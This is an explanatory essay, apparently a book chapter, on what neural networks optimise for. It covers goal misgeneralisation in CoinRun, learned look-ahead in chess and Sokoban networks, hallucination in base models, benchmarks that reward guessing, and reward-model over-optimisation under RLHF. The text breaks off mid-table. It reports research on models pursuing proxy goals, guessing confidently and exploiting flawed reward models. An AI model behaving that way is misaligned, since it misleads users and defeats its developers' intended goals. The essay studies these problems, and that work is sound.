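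The agent remained competent because training tested its competence. The obstacles varied constantly across levels, and a badly timed jump could end the attempt whichever goal the agent was pursuing. But the coin was always in the same position relative to the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this argument more generally. A robustly capable agent must have learned how its environment works, but if that environment is ambiguous between goals, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one.

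When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. The extra pressure to seek the coin was slight. If an agent running right hit misplaced coins by accident half the time, it would lose half of the 10 points in 2% of levels, an average of 0.1 points per level. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

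The agent's behaviour in the training levels fits "go to the wall" as well as "go right", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The system also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps the training program calculate updates. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two outputs therefore responded to different things, and neither responded to the coin.

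Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a misgeneralising agent counts as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' formula, which compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of behaviour. They applied it to paths they had written themselves in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered at random had a 7% probability. By this test the CoinRun agent has a goal, though the wrong one. They state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation in the sense of an internal search. The CoinRun agent could steer towards the right-hand end through a fixed habit of running right and jumping over obstacles.

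### When training prefers the simpler goal

The 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't hold for every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy led to different behaviour. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce. Agents in the corner and key mazes kept pursuing the proxy until the two goals led to different behaviour in about 10% of training levels, compared with about 1% in the dish maze.

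Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may fail to teach an agent the intended goal if levels that distinguish it from another goal are rare. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once an agent's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop without correcting it. The proof doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

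They also tested a remedy that chooses levels by *regret*, the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the training program keeps returning to those levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on a separate program that calculated the best possible reward exactly. When the training program had to estimate that reward from the agent's attempts, one version did worse than ordinary training in the key maze.

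To say that training favours simple goals, we need a measure of simplicity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use one called the *local learning coefficient*. Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a landscape, and the height at that point is the average regret. Some policies lie in a broad basin, where many parameters can change without affecting the agent's behaviour much, while others lie in a narrow basin because many parameters need precise values.

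The coefficient λ describes how quickly the basin's volume shrinks as we permit less error above its lowest point. The volume is roughly proportional to the permitted error raised to the power λ, so halving the permitted error halves the volume if λ is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if λ is 3. A policy with a small λ is simple in the sense that many parameter settings produce it.

Elliott and colleagues prove that an idealised learner trades simplicity against performance. After n episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of:

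n × regret + λ × ln n

The first term grows much faster than the second, so simplicity counts for most early in training. The learner switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one at roughly the point where:

n ÷ ln n = difference in λ ÷ difference in regret

Suppose the coefficients differ by 200. If the complex policy's regret is lower by 0.1, the switch comes after about 20,000 episodes, and if it is lower by only 0.01, after about 250,000. If the two policies earn exactly the same, as in the original CoinRun levels, no amount of training favours a switch.

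This learner keeps a weighting over all parameter settings at once, which gradient descent doesn't do, and nobody has worked out the exact relation between the two. Elliott and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on real networks in an open 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training went through three stages, with long plateaus and quick changes between them:

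| Stage | Behaviour | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks trained with the same settings. With some other settings, networks skipped the second stage. An agent whose training had stopped in the second stage would have looked like a case of goal misgeneralisation, which Elliott and colleagues call "arguably" an example of the same preference for simplicity. Their measurements support that view, but the measurements come from one very small game in which the networks eventually learned to find the cheese.

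Their companion paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), reports that the network's internal organisation kept getting simpler in the third stage, after its behaviour had mostly stopped changing. Two checkpoints can therefore behave alike but work differently inside.

What counts as simple for a network is hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, then gave them pairs of objects, many of them new to the agents. In these tests, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both experiments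 used mazes and broadly similar networks, so details such as the objects or the images presumably explain the difference.

Brown and Young's agents had consistent preferences even in situations that training had not covered. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores. Agents trained to reach one object and then another still favoured features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agents' preference for crosses grew stronger and they learned less about the second object's colour. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably, so knowing an agent's most recent reward isn't enough to predict what it will steer towards.

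### Look-ahead in a chess network

None of these experiments shows whether a network works out the consequences of its moves. The best-studied case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests promising moves, and the search program explores what might follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network passes each position through its 15 layers once and gives a probability to every legal move. Even without search, its rating on Lichess, an online chess site, is above 2600.

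They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each has a single best line of play. In one, White moves a knight, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. A player who counts only material will reject the knight move because it loses the knight.

To test whether the network represented the rook move before choosing the knight move, Jenner and colleagues used a *probe*, a small model trained to read a particular fact from another network's activations. The probe was 92% accurate at identifying the square where White's second move would land, based on the activations for the starting position. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was only 15% accurate, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

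A network may contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also intervened on its activations. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. Doing this to the square of the player's second move reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Among most other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged the equivalent of a fall from 50% to about 37%.

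They also found a route the information takes. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much each square's representation draws on the others. One of them often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one weight to zero reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Other parts of the network connect squares according to how each piece moves. In the knight puzzle, blocking the rook-like connections from the rook's future square should hide that the rook gives checkmate there. Blocking connections in this way had an effect at least as large as that drop from 50% to 18% in 60% of the puzzles tested.

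This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but it covers only puzzles that the network got right, and only one line of play at a time. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) gives evidence that the same network considers alternative lines and uses information from up to seven turns ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

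Strong play alone would not have revealed any of this. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a network to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, with no search program attached. This shows only that excellent chess doesn't require a search program at playing time. People sometimes cite it as proof that excellent chess requires no search at all, but Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's and may have learned to look ahead too.

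### When the network finds the right move and plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong. They converted each layer's activations into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice and 45.6% ended in checkmate. The network usually played a quiet move instead.

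The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Probes could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and interfering with the look-ahead still reduced the correct move's probability. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these positions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the original weight on threats was sometimes useful.

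Leela's network learns to match the moves that its search program explores most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average, so a faulty training objective doesn't explain the network's mistakes. These positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have carried over a habit of safe play that usually helps. Its estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose in 97% of the puzzles, so two outputs of one system conflicted, as with CoinRun's critic.

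Researchers studying what a model optimises for could therefore find a working look-ahead mechanism, correctly identify the checkmate it leads to, and still predict the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar cases in which a language model outputs a false answer after misleading examples in the prompt, even though the right answer can be read from its middle layers.

### Plans in Sokoban, foraging and verse

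In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by RL. The network had no built-in planning program and wasn't trained to predict the results of its moves. It is recurrent, meaning it carries activations forward from one step to the next.

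Bush and colleagues used probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these form a map of the route ahead, and the researchers could watch the network build and revise it over successive steps of computation. To test whether the map controlled behaviour, they added activations that represented a different route. In levels with a short path and a long one, this could make the agent take the long path.

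*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's activations represent the direction a box will move from each square. The network extends chains of these moves forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a chain runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. Of the networks described here, this one comes closest to running a search that a programmer would recognise, because it builds possible routes and discards those that fail.

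An agent's path can also be predictable from its network's activations without a plan of this kind. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a recurrent network to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 grid. The network was also trained to track its own position, but was not instructed to plan. The agent explored new territory in loops, then moved mostly between food patches it had already found. A decoder could predict its position from its activations at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a strong sign of planning. It is weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments provide, because a decoder could also predict the path of an agent with regular habits. A better test would be to replace the supposed destination inside the network and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

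In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of that sort on a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Before it began that line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", which did not rhyme. The planned ending therefore affected the words that came before it.

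Not every language model does this. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) found that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, improvised on the same rhyming task. On programming problems, it planned only some of the time.

### Why training might produce search

In 2019, before any of these findings, Hubinger and colleagues described several conditions that might lead training to produce a network that searches, but called them very poorly understood.

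One condition that seems to favour search is variety, but only when simple reactions fail. If a task presents too many situations for a network to learn a response to each, a general method of working out responses will do better. Chess and Sokoban are good examples because they keep producing new positions in which a small difference changes the right move. CoinRun also has endless levels, but running right and reacting to nearby obstacles works in nearly all of them.

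Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a search routine can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, so a training process that prefers simple solutions may arrive at one. The results on the local learning coefficient give more support to the claim that training prefers simple solutions than to the claim that this preference leads to search. Training found simple policies first, but the simplest were fixed habits such as moving up and left. A preference for simplicity favours search only after such habits stop earning reward.

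The network must also be able to do enough computation to plan. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to help, because it lets a network continue a calculation from one step to the next, and they expected pressure to answer quickly to discourage search. The Sokoban networks are recurrent and solve more levels when given extra steps of computation before their first move. The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied keeps no memory between moves, but its 15 layers are evidently enough for some look-ahead.

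Leela is a problem for another of their suggestions, that a built-in search program would leave the network less need to learn its own search. Leela has such a program, but its network learned to look ahead anyway. This is probably because the network was trained to predict the search program's choices, and looking ahead is a good way to predict a program that looks ahead. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argued that a system that has to predict or imitate people may need to reproduce some of their planning. The rhyming model fits this suggestion, because people who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, but one example can't show that the model does so because it learned to imitate them.

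These findings make learned search much less speculative than it was in 2019, but they give less support to the idea that networks acquire lasting objectives of their own. Leela's network looks ahead from the current position and starts again at the next move. The Sokoban network's plans end at marked squares visible on the board, and the language model drops "rabbit" once the line is finished. A planner with a standing objective would keep making new plans for the same goal in unfamiliar situations, even where that goal no longer earned reward. The CoinRun agent kept pursuing the same goal after it stopped earning reward, but nobody has shown that the agent plans. To show both in one network, researchers would need to separate the reward from its usual proxy, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and then read and alter the network's plans to see which of the two they lead to.

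## A model trained only to predict text

Leela's network learned chess by predicting which moves a search program would favour. A base model, a language model straight out of pretraining, similarly learns by predicting text. Nobody has yet scored anything it wrote. Every chatbot and coding agent starts as a base model, so it makes sense to ask what base models optimise for before asking what later training adds.

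### Matching the text and being right

The average loss in pretraining is known as cross-entropy. For a single prompt, it works out as:

cross-entropy = −sum over continuations of (share of texts with that continuation × ln of the model's probability for it)

Suppose many texts contain the words "Summer is warmer than winter because the Earth is". In 70% of them the next word is "closer", which begins the wrong explanation, and in 30% it is "tilted", which begins the right one. The table compares four models on this invented example, with losses in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

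| Model | Probability of "closer" | Probability of "tilted" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the texts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Nearly always wrong | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Nearly always right | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The model that is nearly always right has the worst loss, because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to the wrong answer, which appears in 70% of the texts. Gradient descent would push the model towards that answer.

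Predicting 0.7 and 0.3 gives the lowest possible loss. If q is the probability of "closer", the loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0.7. More generally, *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains that cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the texts and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model and the texts. The entropy, here 0.61, is variation that no model can predict, so training can reduce only the divergence. The divergence is 2.62 for the model that is nearly always right, and zero only when the model's probabilities exactly match those in the texts. Neither term measures whether the predictions are true.

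### Where quality enters

People can still bring quality in by choosing the texts, the prompt and the method of picking words.

Suppose the developer's filter removes 90% of the wrong texts and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. Out of every 1,000 texts, 270 right ones and 70 wrong ones remain, so the best prediction now gives "tilted" a probability of 0.79. The loss function has not changed, and the judgement of quality came from the filter. That judgement is usually a proxy too. The company Hugging Face built its 2024 dataset FineWeb-Edu from web pages that a classifier, trained on a language model's ratings, rated as educational. Such a filter could easily give a page that reads like a lesson a higher score than a page that is correct.

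The prompt matters because the 70/30 split is an average over very different documents. In astronomy textbooks the next word might be "tilted" 99% of the time, so a model that adjusts its predictions to the type of document will have a lower loss. Users can exploit this. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* relays a story in which someone got a poor answer from a GPT model, then got a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer the question. This is only an anecdote, but the arithmetic would lead us to expect the result.

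A prompt can also make the output worse. In 2021 OpenAI reported that Codex, a GPT model it had further trained on public code, wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. This happened even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap grew with model size. A good predictor should behave this way, since a file with some bugs probably has more. Codex is obsolete, and coding models now go through a lot of RL. But Sandmann and colleagues mention that language models give false answers after misleading examples in the prompt, which seems to be the same effect.

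The last step is decoding, which picks words using the model's probabilities. Sampling in proportion to them would produce "closer" 70% of the time, and always taking the likeliest word would produce it every time. A common setting called temperature (T) can give results between these two. It raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature of 0.5 gives "closer" a probability of 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. When the likeliest word is a mistake, lowering the temperature therefore makes that mistake more frequent.

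*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes how errors accumulate and quality falls as a model writes more. Pretraining measures the model's loss on human text, but when the model writes, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. The standard remedy is to rule out unlikely words, which improves quality but reduces variety. Among the models tested, which had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated errors at about the same rate as the smaller ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes confident falsehoods and sameness of output as two forms of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and what they should reflect.

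### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for whether it is true. They reasoned that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to sound human. Either way it is indifferent to truth, even when it happens to be right. They conceded that having no intentions proves little by itself, since a rock has none either. But unlike a rock, ChatGPT produces text that looks like sincere assertion.

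This argument works better against a base model than against ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's ratings as well as on prediction. A base model's training would push it towards "closer" regardless of the facts about the Earth.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) replies that a system can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. Routledge adds that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, so an actor rehearsing a script is not bullshitting, despite being indifferent to whether the lines are true.

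The compass comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limits of the reply. A magnet next to a compass pulls the needle away from north, and a common mistake in the training text pulls a base model away from the truth in the same way. When the likely text is false, the model still predicts it, so Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that it doesn't steer towards truth. Its output can still be informative, because on many subjects most writers are right.

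"Indifferent" could also wrongly suggest that the network holds no information about truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) cites evidence that a model's activations carry signals about whether its answers are accurate. A model may therefore contain information about truth that doesn't determine what it writes, much as Leela's network could find the right move but play another.

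### What good prediction requires

Defenders of text prediction often argue that a model can't predict text well without representing the world the text describes. Dalla Riva (2026) gives an exact version of this claim in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*.

A model might be trained on a large set of stories in which someone hides a key, half the time in a drawer and half the time in a box. When a character later goes to fetch it, the text names the correct place 90% of the time. A model that keeps track of the key can assign the correct place a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33. A model that treats the two situations as the same can do no better than assign 0.5 to each word, which gives a loss of 0.69, or 0.37 higher.

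Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it distinguishes every pair of situations that the training text distinguishes. The simplest such model ignores all other differences. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach that loss. The experiments used very small networks, and the "situations" were the languages of translated books, so the results support the mathematics more than any claim about large models.

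In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without showing it the board. Using probes, they could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When they changed those activations to represent a different board position, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in that position.

So prediction can produce competence, but the model will also use that competence to predict errors. A model that represents the tilt of the Earth's axis still has to predict that a struggling pupil will write "closer", and learning more about pupils will make it better at reproducing their mistakes. Dalla Riva's analysis predicts that pressure towards simplicity will first remove the distinctions that help prediction least, so the model may also lack some that matter a great deal to a user.

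### One model, many writers

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus proposed that a base model is a *simulator*. On this view, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the objects that obey those laws. The laws of physics govern how a thief runs, but they don't share his aim of escaping. Similarly, a base model can write both sides of an argument, and each side may have aims that the model as a whole lacks. From this, janus concluded that a model trained on prediction can simulate agents with any aims.

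The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues made a similar case in 2023, describing chatbots as playing roles. Their best example is a game of Twenty Questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A human player would normally have picked one object at the start, whereas the chatbot had only given answers that such a player could have given.

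This view explains the puzzling way early language models could pursue a goal competently for a page and then drop it when the scene changed. The networks behind Go programs play to win from any position, whereas a base model given the same position in a story may continue with a win, a blunder or something unrelated to the game.

The comparison with physics fails when a character needs information that the model lacks. Somebody who writes in an obituary that a woman was born on 4 April has presumably checked. A model imitating that writer will produce a date in the same assured tone, but the date may be a guess, so it is misleading to call the result a faithful simulation of the writer.

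### Why prediction produces confident errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model can be expected to produce such falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model "calls" a statement valid if it gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

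error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if that total were too high or too low, rescaling the statements' probabilities would lower the loss.

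For example, a person's birthday may be missing from the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which make up half the test. Since it classifies nothing as valid, δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

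Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of such gaps with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next observation will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem allows for sample size, which lowers the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model to roughly 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

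The rule doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that references to books and articles usually appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Another cause is that models process tokens rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

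The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala had no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacked. The newer proof separates valid statements from errors but still assumes the training text is free of errors.

Hallucination is still not inevitable for AI systems in general. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate. But it would be a very poor predictor of text, because obituaries, for example, rarely contain "I don't know" in place of a date.

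A base model's uncertainty shows up when it answers the same question many times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that training on cross-entropy will often make a model calibrated over the meanings of its answers, so that answers it gives 60% of the time, however it words them, are right about 60% of the time. The prediction holds only for questions like those in training, and only if the model can tell in advance what kinds of answer it is likely to give. There is no reason to expect the same after RL. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before RL and worse after.

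### Marking that rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on how developers test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they can end up selecting for guessing even if no single training update rewards it.

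A test of this used 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from 2025. In one condition, the model answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the same change raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected this improvement, even though it removed many false answers.

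Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the penalty is L points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L), which is 50% for one point and 75% for three. Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without a second answer, so the marking scheme did affect its behaviour. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

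This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix. It is weaker evidence that they are the main reason hallucinations persist, since hallucination rates have fallen substantially while most benchmarks kept the same scoring. It also doesn't show that a model guesses to score well, because a habit of answering that was left over from pretraining and never corrected would look the same on a test with no stated penalty for wrong answers.

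### Whether a predictor steers

A base model was selected for predicting the text its developer chose, so it might also tend to make text more predictable. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* relates the simulator view to predictive processing, a theory of the brain as minimising its prediction errors. In active inference, a branch of this theory, a creature can reduce its errors by changing its predictions or by changing the world to fit them, as when someone who expects to be warm puts on a coat. A base model that worked this way might write dull text, or push its users towards dull replies, because dull text is easier to predict.

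Ordinary pretraining doesn't train a model to make text easier to predict, because the text is fixed in advance and each update only adjusts the parameters to predict the next token better. Dalla Riva notes that text written by models now ends up in the training data of later ones, so earlier models partly shape what later models learn to predict. But training adjusts the new model to fit that text and doesn't reward the old model for having made it easy to predict.

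The text that models generate also counts against the suspicion. Cao and colleagues report that earlier studies found entropy per step rising as models wrote more, meaning that their predictions of each next word became less certain. If a system steered towards predictable text, entropy should fall instead. Base models can get stuck repeating a phrase, which is extremely predictable, but this happens mostly when the decoding method keeps choosing the most likely word.

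Whether a base model searches is a more open question. If it does search to predict people who plan, it probably looks for ways to reach the writer's goal, such as checkmate in the record of a chess game.

Flint's test of interfering with a system partway through gives a clearer answer about steering. If someone changes "tilted" to "closer" in a half-finished explanation of the seasons, a base model will often go on to attribute them to the Earth's distance from the Sun. It has no tendency of its own to return to the right answer. But if the explanation is part of a story about a meticulous science editor, the model will probably have the editor spot and correct the mistake. Its behaviour then steers towards accuracy for as long as the text makes such an editor likely.

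## Chat models trained on people's ratings

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on good replies and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to favour the kinds of reply that people like. RLHF is the main reason people say that chatbots optimise for approval.

### Turning comparisons into scores

RL requires a score for every answer, and a training run produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model on them to predict how people would rate other answers. Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than giving consistent marks out of ten.

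A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the one the rater chooses. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, with the rater's actual choice in place of the next token.

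Suppose 70% of raters prefer the confident but false essay about the seasons to the correct, plodding one. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the false essay higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. A model that has learned this difference predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of zero doesn't mark the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

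Reward models also make their own mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Raters may have liked some apologetic answers, but apologising all the time doesn't make a chatbot better.

### Training against the scores

During RL, the reward model scores the policy's answers. It was trained on answers from earlier models, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this shift as one of the central problems of RLHF.

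To limit the problem, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the distance by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL divergence = average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability), over the answers the new policy writes

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It is large if the new policy often writes answers that the starting policy would hardly ever have written. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of:

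average score − c × KL divergence

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the solution:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score ÷ c)

Suppose the starting policy writes the correct essay 80% of the time and the false one 20% of the time, and the false essay scores 0.85 higher. With c at 1, the false essay's share rises to 37%, a divergence of 0.08 nats. With c at 0.25, its share rises to 88%, a divergence of 1.08 nats. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it would also hold back a policy moving towards the correct essay.

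RLHF optimises predicted approval, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Accuracy counts only if it raises the reward model's score, which depends on what the raters noticed and liked.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens to the true score as optimisation pushes the predicted score up. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

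They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing any parameters. The other method was RL, mostly with no KL penalty. In both cases the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true scores follow these formulas:

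best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

RL: true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the true score rises at first, and b describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

The true score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). For RL, the slope is a − b × ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). For example, if a is twice b, the RL peak is at d ≈ 2.72, which corresponds to a divergence of about 7.4 nats.

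The divergence for best-of-n depends only on n:

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

For best-of-16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, so d is 1.35. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers written (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
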